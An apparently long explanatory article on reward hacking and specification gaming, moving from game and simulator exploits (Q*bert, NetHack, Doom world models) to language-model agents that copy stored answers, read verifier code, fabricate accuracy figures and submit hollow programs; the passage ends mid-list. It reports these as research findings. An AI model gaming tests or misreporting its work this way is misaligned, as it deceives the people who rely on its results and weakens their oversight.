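The best policy did not find the blinking level reliably, and it scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. Its average score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight games at about 970,000 points and 22 at about 6,000 would produce almost exactly those two figures, so the agent probably never scored near its average.

The same network played all 30 games and always chose the action with the highest output. The games differed only in how they started, because the wrapper began each one with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the agent did nothing. This difference determined whether the agent reached the bug. Earlier in training, the saved policies from all three runs had scored exactly the same in every test game. Small changes at the start usually kept the agent from reaching the blinking level, though they didn't disrupt ordinary play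 on the first levels.

The policy evidently depended on a particular sequence of positions, which broke if the game was slightly out of step. But the route must have tolerated some variation, because the algorithm averaged 50 noisy networks in each round and the averaged network still reached the bug in more than a quarter of its games. The result doesn't show how many other routes lead to the same bug. With more training, the agent might have learned a separate route for each start.

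An exploit that works only some of the time can still dominate training, as can a maze wall that only occasionally lets the agent through. Although this exploit failed in 22 of 30 games, the agent's average score was almost 16 times that of the policy from the second-best run. Testers can also easily miss an exploit like this. Someone who watched this agent play three randomly chosen games would have had about a 39 percent chance of seeing nothing odd, and someone who watched only the agents from the other two runs might never have suspected a bug.

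The game's score counter restarts from zero after 99,999, so it must have rolled over many times. If the wrapper had calculated reward simply as the change in the counter, each rollover would have subtracted about 100,000 points from the agent's reward. Since the recorded totals came close to a million, the wrapper presumably corrected for this. The correction was sensible, but it also let the agent use the exploit to score far more than the game could display.

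### When the wrapper and the game disagree

Different people often write the wrapper and the game, and the two can behave in unintended ways together even when each works as intended. The StarCraft II agents exploited such a combination when they left the battle to the game's built-in player. In this benchmark, a separate agent controls each unit of an army in a small battle. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team's first experiments gave no extra reward for partial progress, a technique called reward shaping. The rewards rose, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight.

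When the researchers looked at the agents' behavior, they saw the units were running out of bounds. This beat the built-in player, which Foerster describes as "pretty competent," and running in one direction is far easier to learn than coordinating several units in combat.

The wrapper's developers intended the agents' units either to fight under the agents' control or to lose. The combined software also allowed a state in which the battle continued under the built-in player's control. From there, the agents could get any result the built-in player could achieve. Removing their attack commands would not have prevented this, because they did not need to attack. Removing their movement commands would have, but it would also have ruined the task. The researchers instead changed the boundary logic, which kept the built-in player from intervening and left the agents with all their commands.

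The claim that the environment was at fault is easier to defend here than in most cases. The reward had no shaping and was apparently given for winning, which is what the researchers wanted, and the agents' side did win.

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board, which exposed a gap in how the competing programs interacted. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and produced the coordinates of its next move. Its output units had values that grew exponentially, so it could choose squares extremely far away.

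Evolution produced a program that won many games by immediately playing on a very distant square. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. A square board that extends 100,000 squares from the center in every direction has about 40 billion squares. At one byte per square, it would need 40 gigabytes of memory, far more than a student's computer had in 1997.

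Paykin and colleagues use limited memory as an example of a gap between a high-level language and the language it compiles to. A program in the high-level language can use unlimited memory, but the compiled program stops with an error if it needs more than a fixed number of memory cells. The error has no counterpart in the high-level language, so any input that triggers it is an exploit. In the tournament, the intended machine had an infinite board, which no implementation could provide. A program could have come much closer by storing only the occupied squares, since a distant move would then add just one entry to a list.

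Limiting the action space would have worked here. A rule that moves must stay within 1,000 squares of the center would prevent the crash, because the coordinates in a command determine how much memory an opponent needs. A rule that each move must be within 1,000 squares of the previous one would be weaker, since a player could gradually move outward. The designer can tell which commands are dangerous without knowing the state of the game, which was not true of the disabled gripper or the StarCraft units.

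The referee would still need a rule for what happens after an illegal move. Paykin and colleagues give an example of how a repair can go wrong here. A program prints a number that can never be negative in the high-level language but can be in the compiled version. If the programmer adds a check that skips printing negative numbers, the compiled program can now print nothing, which was also impossible before. Printing 0 instead leaves no unintended behavior. In the tournament, a referee that ignored a distant move and waited for another might let a player stall forever.

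### Items that existed only on the screen

A verifier must detect success from something measurable, such as a line in a score table or a symbol on the screen. The designer assumes that this sign appears only when the agent has done the task. If the agent produces the sign without doing the task, the verifier records a false success.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes agents that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things, with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The agents had ten minutes to obtain a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled human player more than 20 minutes. They earned a reward for each item they obtained along the way, from logs and planks to iron tools. A network that started from random settings earned almost nothing, so the researchers first trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online gameplay videos.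 They then improved it with reinforcement learning over about 1.3 million episodes.

Dharna and colleagues report that an agent trained in this way found a glitch in the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the game has filled in the ingredients, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use it, and the game doesn't record a crafting event, but the reward function counted the item as obtained.

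The glitch is nearly harmless for human players, since a crafting table that can't be placed on the ground is useless. It became an exploit when the researchers based a reward on what the inventory showed. The game distinguishes real crafting from the glitch, so a verifier that checked for crafting events could presumably have rejected the false items. Logs and ore would have needed a different check, because players collect them instead of crafting them.

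The exploit also hurt the agent later in the episode. The agent got the reward for a crafting table but had no table, so it could not make the wooden pickaxe that leads to stone, iron and eventually diamonds. Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers considered this the main reason the agent failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe.

That account is hard to reconcile with the published results. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that the agent trained from the general imitation network learned every step up to making furnaces and mining iron ore, which requires a pickaxe. The agent did not learn to smelt the ore, and the paper attributes this to the very low chance that the imitation network would try smelting. The two accounts may concern different training runs, or the agent may have made some items and faked others, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to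 the glitch.

The glitch did not cause trouble when the researchers trained the imitation network further on videos of the early game before starting reinforcement learning. The resulting agent earned a reward of about 25, compared with about 13 without that step. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. The researchers did not have to remove a command or repair the game. The agent could already make real tools, which led to rewards that false ones could not, so using the glitch would have gained it a small reward at once but lost it much larger ones later.

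This protection relies on incentives, and it works only if the agent can succeed without faking items. The environment still allowed false items. If an episode ended just after the crafting table, the agent would lose nothing by faking one.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 whose levels are different each time. The NetHack Learning Environment is a wrapper for training agents on the game. In one of its tasks, the agent has to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The journey is long and dangerous, and the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the Oracle. According to *Motif* (2023), by Klissarov and colleagues, no earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

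Their method added a second reward to the one for reaching the Oracle. They showed a language model short messages from the game, such as "The door opens," and had it choose which ones it preferred. They used these choices to train a reward function that rewarded the agent for events that looked like progress. The agent then completed the task in about 30 percent of its attempts, according to the 2023 paper, or 40 percent, according to Dharna and colleagues.

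When the researchers looked at how the agent was doing this, they found that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for up to thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. The agent killed the mold and ate it. During the hallucination, other monsters appeared on the screen as random creatures, and one might eventually look like the Oracle. The wrapper checked only whether a character that looked like the Oracle was next to the agent, so it marked the task complete when one of these monsters was beside it.

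The agent also had to suppress its normally useful habit of attacking adjacent monsters, because a dead monster can't take on the Oracle's appearance. It had to stay beside the monster and survive until the monster looked like the Oracle. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster. If a monster took on a new appearance every turn, chosen uniformly from 400 kinds, the agent would have to wait 277 turns for a 50% chance of seeing the Oracle.

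The error was in the verifier, not in NetHack. The verifier's designers assumed that whatever looked like the Oracle was the Oracle, but the game deliberately makes the screen misleading when the player's character is hallucinating. No reasonable restriction on the agent's commands would have helped, since playing the game properly requires moving, fighting, eating and waiting.

*Motif* also reports results for a version of the task that counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent succeeded less often but still did well, so the method could also find the real Oracle. This change rules out hallucination, but the verifier still relies on appearances. Checking the Oracle's actual position in the game's memory would also rule out any other disguise.

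### What stronger search exposed

Earlier methods had not found the hallucination trick, although the game and the wrapper had always allowed it. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' suggestion that the language model's preferences made the search more powerful, so the agent explored further and reached rarer parts of the game. Consistent with this, an agent trained only on the reward for reaching the Oracle did not find the trick, probably because it almost never received that reward by any route. The added reward favored survival and fighting, which an agent needs in order to wait for a yellow mold and kill it. The same explanation applies to the tuned half-cheetah agent, whose designers had improved the search and left the simulator unchanged.

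However, the strength of the search can't be the whole explanation. Klissarov and colleagues also trained an agent after rewording their instructions to the language model with almost no change in meaning, and this agent learned to go down into the dungeon and find the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference to performance on a separate task that rewarded the game score, so there is no sign that it simply made the agent weaker. It changed which messages the language model preferred, and this apparently steered the agent toward a different solution.

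The same verifier checked both agents and would have accepted a hallucinated Oracle from either. A researcher who had written only the second set of instructions would have seen an agent solve the task as intended and had no reason to suspect the verifier.

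## Exploiting errors in learned simulators

Errors in hand-written physics engines and games come from rules that a programmer chose or forgot. A learned simulator replaces those rules with a neural network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and the agent's action. Developers train the network on recordings of the real environment. The agent then practices inside the network, which saves a lot of time and money if the real environment is slow, expensive or easy to break.

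The agent has the same commands in the network as in the real environment, but the network determines what they do. During training, the network supplies the transition function P, and the real environment is the P̂ the designer has in mind. The gap between P and P̂ includes any outcome that the network allows and the real environment doesn't.

### Learning a game from recordings

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a learned simulator for a task in the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, which the agent must dodge by moving left and right. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive trials.

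The researchers first recorded the actions and screen images from 10,000 trials of Doom played by an agent that moved at random. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent was about to die, from the current numbers, the action and the network's own memory of earlier steps. This second network could then run without Doom, taking each prediction as its next input. Finally, an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the 1,088 weights of a simple controller so that it survived as long as possible inside the second network.

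Training corrects a network only in situations that occur in the recordings. A random player survives about 210 steps on average, so the recordings probably contained few of the situations that a skilled player meets after 1,000 steps. The network still makes predictions in situations missing from the recordings, but training has not corrected them.

Recordings can also omit an entire kind of event. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published system for a four-legged robot. The one recording its developers released covers 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, during which the robot never falls. Singh trained new simulators on this recording, trained policies inside them, and ran the policies in a conventional physics engine, where the simulated robot fell or stood still. The missing falls may not fully explain this, since the recording is also far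 smaller than the 6 million steps the developers reported using.

### Fireballs that never formed

In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that their Doom agent had found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all during some trials. If a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way, which is impossible in the real game.

Doom handles the player's position and the fireballs in separate pieces of code, but the network produces both with the same calculation, and the agent's action is one of its inputs. An unusual pattern of movements can therefore disturb the numbers that represent a fireball. Taking away commands would not have helped, because the agent needs to move left and right to dodge real fireballs.

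The controller also received the network's hidden state, the numbers that serve as its memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. The people who reprogrammed *Super Mario World* using a game controller had to study the console's memory first, whereas this agent could read the simulator's memory at every step.

Withholding the hidden state would probably make such tricks harder to find, but it can also lower performance. In a car-racing game, the researchers' controller scored 906 on average with the hidden state and 632 without it. That controller trained in the real game and used the network only as a source of information, so it could not gain reward by exploiting the network's wrong predictions.

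### What randomness fixed and what it cost

The Doom network gives probabilities for several possible next states, and the program picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the network gives a 5 percent chance that a fireball forms, that chance rises to 9 percent at τ = 1.3, stays at 5 percent at τ = 1, falls to 0.3 percent at τ = 0.5, and is practically zero at τ = 0.1.

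Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game over 100 trials. The scores are average survival times in steps, with standard deviations.

| Temperature τ | Score in the network | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
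| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |

At τ = 0.1 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy got a nearly perfect score, so the agent had no reason to learn to dodge, and in the real game it did no better than a random player. This failure is cruder than making fireballs disappear because the agent did not have to discover an exploit.

More randomness helped for two reasons, though the table doesn't show how much each contributed. It brought back events to which the network gave a low probability, and it made precise tricks unreliable. (The Q*bert agent's route to the blinking level was similarly fragile.) But it also made fireballs move less predictably than in the real game, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. At τ = 1.3 the task became so hard that the agent learned a less successful, though more consistent, strategy.

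The researchers needed the real game to find the best temperature, because anyone who had only the network's scores would have chosen τ = 0.1.

### How much a small error can matter

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, limits how wrong a simulator can be about the value of a policy. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator gets them right, the original lemma puts the error in any policy's value at no more than

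γδ / (1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is too pessimistic over long horizons. It adds a new error at every step, even for trials in which the simulation has already gone wrong. They prove a smaller bound,

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)),

and give an example that reaches it exactly, so no smaller bound can hold in general.

In a version of their example, an agent stands on a ledge and earns a reward of 1 at every step. In reality, it has a 1 percent chance of falling off for good at each step, but the simulator leaves this out, so δ = 0.01.

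| γ | Value in the simulator | Real value | Error | Original bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |

The ledge's value in the simulator is 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. The simulator overstates the ledge's real value by 9 percent with a horizon of 10 steps and by almost 100 percent with a horizon of 100, although each single prediction is equally accurate in both cases.

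The lemma concerns one policy at a time, but a designer mostly needs the simulator to rank policies correctly. A simulator that sometimes rates two policies as equal when one is better would be good enough, as long as it never ranks the worse one higher. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when the agent can choose from all policies, or even from all nearly optimal ones, the simulator must rank some pair in the wrong order unless it ranks every policy correctly or rates them all as equal.

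Many of these reversals are too small to matter. The same paper shows that no reversal can exceed ε in both the simulator and reality if the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends H only to 101 steps. These results describe which reversals exist, but training may never find the worst ones.

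### Why the chosen policy is worse than average

A simulator whose estimates are correct on average can still overestimate the policy an optimizer picks. Suppose two policies are both worth 10 in reality, and the simulator's estimate of each is independently either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The optimizer picks the policy with the higher estimate. At least one estimate is 12 in three cases out of four, so the chosen policy's estimate averages 11. With ten such policies, the chosen policy's estimate is 12 in all but one case in 1,024.

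Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimization bias. They worked with physics simulators whose masses, friction and other settings, written ξ, they drew at random. J(θ, ξ) is the expected reward of a policy with parameters θ in a simulator with settings ξ, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over n such simulators. The bias is

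b = E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0.

It can't be negative, because in every draw the highest score is at least as high as the truly best policy's score, and that score averages to the second term. In the example with two policies, b is 1. Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected highest score falls or stays the same as n grows, because averaging over more simulators leaves smaller errors for the optimizer to exploit.

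The proof assumes that the errors cancel out on average, but a learned simulator's errors may not. If the recordings contain no falls, ten networks trained on them can all be wrong about falling in the same way, and averaging them won't help. Errors can also make the simulator harder than the real environment. The Doom agent trained at τ = 1.15 did better in the real game than in the network.

Singh's audit suggests that improving a simulator's average accuracy does not guarantee better policies. The developers' released simulator produced policies that could walk in Singh's physics engine. Singh then trained 18 copies of it a little further on data from that engine. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. The evidence comes from one author and covers one robot and one gait, with no tests on hardware.

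### Keeping the agent near the data

One fix is to use the network for only a few steps at a time. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that picks a real state from the recordings, runs the network briefly from there, adds the result to the agent's training data, and starts again from another real state. By Lobel and Parr's calculation, a simulator with δ = 0.01 has at most a 5 percent chance of going wrong within 5 steps, compared with 63 percent within 100. Short runs also make it harder for the agent to find tricks that take a long time to set up.

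A second repair lowers the reward wherever the network is likely to be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the network's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, no policy can score higher in the penalized simulator than it would in reality. The penalty then takes away at least as much as a wrong prediction can add.

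Nobody knows the true error, so developers estimate it with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where there are plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. The legged-robot system that Singh audited subtracts this disagreement from the reward. Yu and colleagues use a related quantity, the largest uncertainty estimate that any network in the ensemble outputs for its own prediction.

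MOReL, another method from 2020, is stricter and ends the simulated trial when the uncertainty passes a threshold. This limits what the agent can do in the simulator, whereas a penalty changes its incentives. Yu and colleagues prefer the penalty because it lets the agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

Their experiments are close to a controlled test because they built their method on Janner and colleagues' method and compared the two. They used 12 sets of recordings from three simulated walkers, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets roughly 0 and an expert roughly 100. The version with the penalty averaged 36.7, and the version without it averaged 23.5. The penalty helped on 11 of the 12 sets, though often by less than the variation between training runs. On the remaining set, recordings of a one-legged hopper controlled by moderately good and expert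 policies, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while imitating the recordings scored 111.9.

The penalty made the biggest difference when the task required behavior that was not in the recordings. The researchers took recordings of a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run straight ahead and rewarded a new agent for running at a 30-degree angle. The agent scored 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it, which beat the best recorded trial (2,312). The unpenalized agent had probably learned something that worked only in the network, but these scores come from the real task and don't show how well it did in the network.

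Some failures of this kind have causes other than exploited errors. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned simulator with the true dynamics, which left no errors to exploit, but methods that rely on such penalties still failed completely on most of the environments. The paper attributes this to the short rollouts. The algorithm must estimate the value of each rollout's last state, and for states that only ever come last, it never gets data to correct that estimate.

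The uncertainty estimates are also less reliable than the proof requires. Singh found that, over 100 steps, disagreement within the ensemble ranked the simulator's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the errors were far larger than the disagreement implied. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68 percent expected from a well-calibrated estimate. The penalty therefore applies in roughly the right places, but it is not reliably large enough for the proof's guarantee to hold. A larger λ can compensate, and Yu and colleagues let the user choose its value.

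### Training robots inside video generators

Developers have recently begun to use large video generators as learned simulators. For a robot, the generator receives camera images and the robot's next movements and produces the frames that should follow. The agent is often a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. Developers also use this approach for games. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the Dreamer 4 system trains a Minecraft agent inside a video model that learned mostly from recordings.

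The verifier in these systems is often another neural network, which classifies generated frames by whether they show that the robot has completed its task. In *PrimeSim* (2026), an episode earns a reward of 1 if the verifier classifies at least one of its frames as a success. If such a verifier wrongly classified one frame in a thousand as a success, at random, about 26 percent of failed episodes with 300 frames would count as successes. An agent can raise that percentage by learning which movements produce frames that the verifier misclassifies.

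*PlayWorld* (2026) reports this kind of exploitation in several of its comparison runs. The robot policies learned actions that made little or no sense in reality but earned high rewards in the video model. A small error in depth or contact was enough to turn a failed grasp into a successful one. It recommends testing the policy on the real robot during training and stopping early.

Video models seem especially unreliable at simulating failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven and found substantial gaps in how well they reproduced the ways robot policies fail and the conditions that turn success into failure. As with the trotting robot, the cause may be too few failures in the training data.

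*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several fixes. Its video model always receives the first frame of the episode and the most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. Many simulated trials begin close to the point where the current policy tends to fail, so the model has fewer steps in which to go wrong. Partway through training, the researchers also run the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the video model on the results.

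The test used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which an ordinary physics simulator stands in for the real environment. Each training method could use 2,500 trials in this simulator per group of tasks. The table gives success rates, in percent, for policies that were first trained to imitate one demonstration per task.

| Training method | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 13.8 |
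| Reinforcement learning in the environment | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| WMPO, an earlier video-model method | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 |

The earlier method gained nothing on long tasks, as one would expect if errors build up over time. Jiang and colleagues more than doubled the success rate on these tasks, although nearly two thirds of attempts still failed. The comparison shows that a policy can learn useful behavior in an imperfect video model, but the two methods also use different video generators, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from preventing exploitation.

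The survey notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. Retraining the video model corrects those errors with real data, but the policy has to try its exploit in the real environment first. That may be acceptable if the result is a missed grasp, but not if it is a dangerous movement. The next version of the policy may also find new errors.

Making the video model more pessimistic does not by itself solve the problem. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), researchers replayed robot actions with small changes and trained a model on the results. When they labeled every changed replay as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, the model became less optimistic but also worse at telling good actions from bad ones. The values it gave to successful and failing actions differed by 0.103, compared with 0.282 for a model trained on correct labels.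 Even the model trained on correct labels brought no statistically established benefit when used to choose the best of several actions.

In some settings, exploitation hardly appears. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards across three training runs on a task in which an agent swings up a two-link pendulum. The paper suggests this is because the agent plans only a short way ahead and makes a new plan after every real step. A wrong prediction can then mislead the agent for one step before it observes the real state again. An agent that trains entirely inside the network doesn't have this protection.

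## Language-model agents in software environments

GenProg, the program-repair system in which one candidate deleted the files of correct answers, is an early example of an agent that acts by writing text. Each candidate was an altered version of a program's source code, and the effects of the changes depended on the computer that ran it.

Lehman and colleagues report two more exploits from GenProg. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another project, researchers limited the processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because time spent sleeping didn't count toward the limit. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function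 or forbidding certain behaviors.

Language-model agents act in much the same way. A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Developers turn it into an agent by running the commands it writes and adding the output to the text, until the model signals that the task is finished. The task might be to repair software, analyze data or set up a service. The verifier usually runs tests on the files the agent leaves behind.

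GenProg found the file deletion through random changes over several generations. A language model has learned from a lot of human writing, including code and manuals, so it can read the names in a folder, infer what a file probably contains and use it in a single attempt.

### A short list of tools

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave agents three tools: a shell, which runs typed commands, an interpreter for the Python programming language, and a tool for reading and writing files. An action consists of a tool and the text sent to it, so even three tools allow many actions. The 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard can form about 10¹⁹⁸ commands of 100 characters. Most do nothing, but the useful ones can start any program on the machine, and each program can read, change or delete whatever the operating system allows.

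The transition function includes the operating system, every installed program and every file on the disk. An agent can use the same file-display command to read the task's instructions in one folder and stored answers in another. The person who chose the agent's tools has probably never looked through most of the folders on the disk.

Removing a tool from such a list often barely changes what the agent can accomplish. An agent without the file tool can still edit files through the shell, and if the shell is removed too, it can start most of the same programs from Python. The restrictions that matter are in the environment: which files exist, which of them the agent may read or change, and what the machine can reach over a network.

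Network connections are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the list of tools. In several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, test environments turned out to be connected to real systems, and agents broke into some of those systems.

### Finished code left in the workspace

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on several kinds of task at once. In the programming tasks, the agent could run shell commands, edit files and submit its work. It had to fix a known fault in a software project or, in the tasks called CodeWorld, add a feature described in a written specification.

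The researchers found that the models were copying finished solutions that were still in the environment. On a task from Django, a web framework, a model found the official fix in the project's version history. On tasks that required a new feature, models recovered the missing code from folders left over from an earlier build, duplicate copies of the source code, and stored software packages.

None of this involved a bug. Programmers keep a version history to look things up in it, and building a program normally leaves copies behind. The people who prepared the tasks surely knew this but had not noticed what it made available to the agent.

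In one early training run, 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld trajectories (records of single attempts) involved copying of this kind, compared with 42.84 percent of those that earned a reward. An attempt that copied was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that did not.

Training can quickly turn such an advantage into a habit. The algorithm makes eight attempts at each task and gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, the score

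Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/7) Σ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other seven attempts. A positive score makes the commands in that attempt more likely in the future, and a negative score makes them less likely. If one attempt copies the finished code and earns 1 while seven honest attempts fail, the copier scores 1 and each of the others scores −1/7. This situation was probably common, because the tasks were hard. When Zhang and colleagues screened 3,122 CodeWorld tasks with a similar model, it failed all eight attempts on 2,566 of them.

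In response, Zhang and colleagues removed the version history that exposed fixes, the build leftovers, the installed copies of the target projects and the duplicate source folders. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals before scoring, so agents could not change the tests. The agents kept all their tools. The researchers don't report how often copying occurred afterward, and the cleanup covers only the copies they had identified.

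The same project provides a comparison between penalizing a behavior and cutting it off. A second language model helped grade a set of office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, and was too lenient. It gave full reward to one attempt in which the software had rejected 90 malformed tool calls over 144 turns. Two training steps later, all 256 office attempts used for training contained malformed calls, and the average reward collapsed.

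The researchers tightened the grading, returned to an earlier version of the model and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each malformed call. The problem came back after 76 steps. They returned to an earlier version again and shortened the attempts, but the problem came back after 57 steps. Finally, they ended each attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call, and training stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps. The small penalty was not enough to prevent the problem, but since they kept the earlier safeguards, we can't tell whether ending the attempt would have been enough by itself.

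### What the environments permit

An exploit requires an environment that permits it and an agent that uses it. The rate of copying in CodeWorld depends on both, so we can't use it to determine how much of the problem came from the environment and how much from the model. Other work from 2026 comes closer to separating the two.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied what environments allow agents to do. While reviewing tasks for a benchmark, they had noticed that an agent concerned only with the reward could get past more than 15 percent of the verifiers without doing the task as intended. They don't name the benchmark or explain how they arrived at the figure, but it led them to search for such weaknesses systematically.

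For this search, the researchers took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which agents do programming and system administration through a shell. To each task they added an instruction to find a way past the verifier without doing the work properly. In more than 40,000 attempts with several models, they found at least one bypass for 395 tasks. They then attacked these tasks again with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Using automated classification and manual spot checks, they confirmed that 331 tasks were exploitable, about 18 percent of the original set. The share ranged from 12.9 to 24.0 percent across the five benchmarks, so the 15 percent that prompted the search was not unusual.

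The resulting collection contains 3,632 trajectories in which an agent got past a verifier. In 2,243 of them, the agent wrote a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 1,071, it made up the expected output instead of computing it. Agents also read the verifier's code or its stored answers (529 trajectories), or replaced programs and libraries on the machine (428). A trajectory can belong to more than one category.

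Protecting files would prevent some of these exploits, but not the hollow programs, because an agent can write one by creating only the file the task calls for, and the tests check too little to reject it. Most of the weaknesses were also specific to individual tasks' verifiers, so the benchmarks' maintainers can't remove them all by repairing the software the tasks share.

Because the agents were instructed to cheat, the 18 percent measures the opportunity to cheat rather than how often agents cheat without such instructions. It probably underestimates that opportunity, since a stronger or more determined attacker might have found more. Even with those instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42 percent of its attempts in the second round, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

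### The same environment with different models

Thaman tested different models in the same environment. The tasks fall into four groups: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. Agents had 15 minutes per task and no network access. Their instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman planted no exploits, but left files related to scoring near the task's own files, as is often the case in public benchmarks.

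A program outside the agent's reach recomputed the correct results to decide whether the agent had succeeded. Separately, a set of rules searched the log of the agent's actions for exploits, so a run could count both as correct and as an exploit. In a manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, three of the flags were wrong and no exploits had been missed.

One task was to extract certain identification codes from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found a file in which the benchmark had already stored the codes, and copied them with two commands. Another task was to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and worked out that it never opened the model. The agent then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. The submission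 passed the checker but failed a hidden recomputation.

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good responses, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, or about 2 and 38 of the roughly 275 scored runs for each model.

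Both models ran in the same environment, so the environment can't explain this difference. General ability doesn't seem to explain it either, since the two models succeeded at similar rates, 77.8 and 81.2 percent. Among the 13 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5 percent, and no recorded exploits, while o3 succeeded almost as often and used exploits in 11.8 percent of its runs.

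The comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning was the cause, because any part of the two models' later training may have differed. Thaman therefore calls it observational. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show the same tendency, and the rates are higher for those that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning, but these models differ in many other ways.

Task difficulty also affects how often a model uses exploits. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, which raised the typical length of an honest solution from 12 commands to 23. All 13 models used exploits more often on these versions. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3, and from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Thaman says the available exploits stayed the same, although the harder versions also contained more decoys. If so, the same exploits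 became more attractive because honest solutions took more work. Similarly, in the maze with the leaking wall, lengthening the honest route by one step could make the exploit the best policy again. A test on easy tasks may therefore underestimate how often a model will use exploits on harder ones.

### The same models in a stricter environment

Thaman also did the reverse and kept the models while changing the environment, in four ways:

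- Reduced file access gave the agent only the current inputs, a folder for its results and a folder for temporary work.
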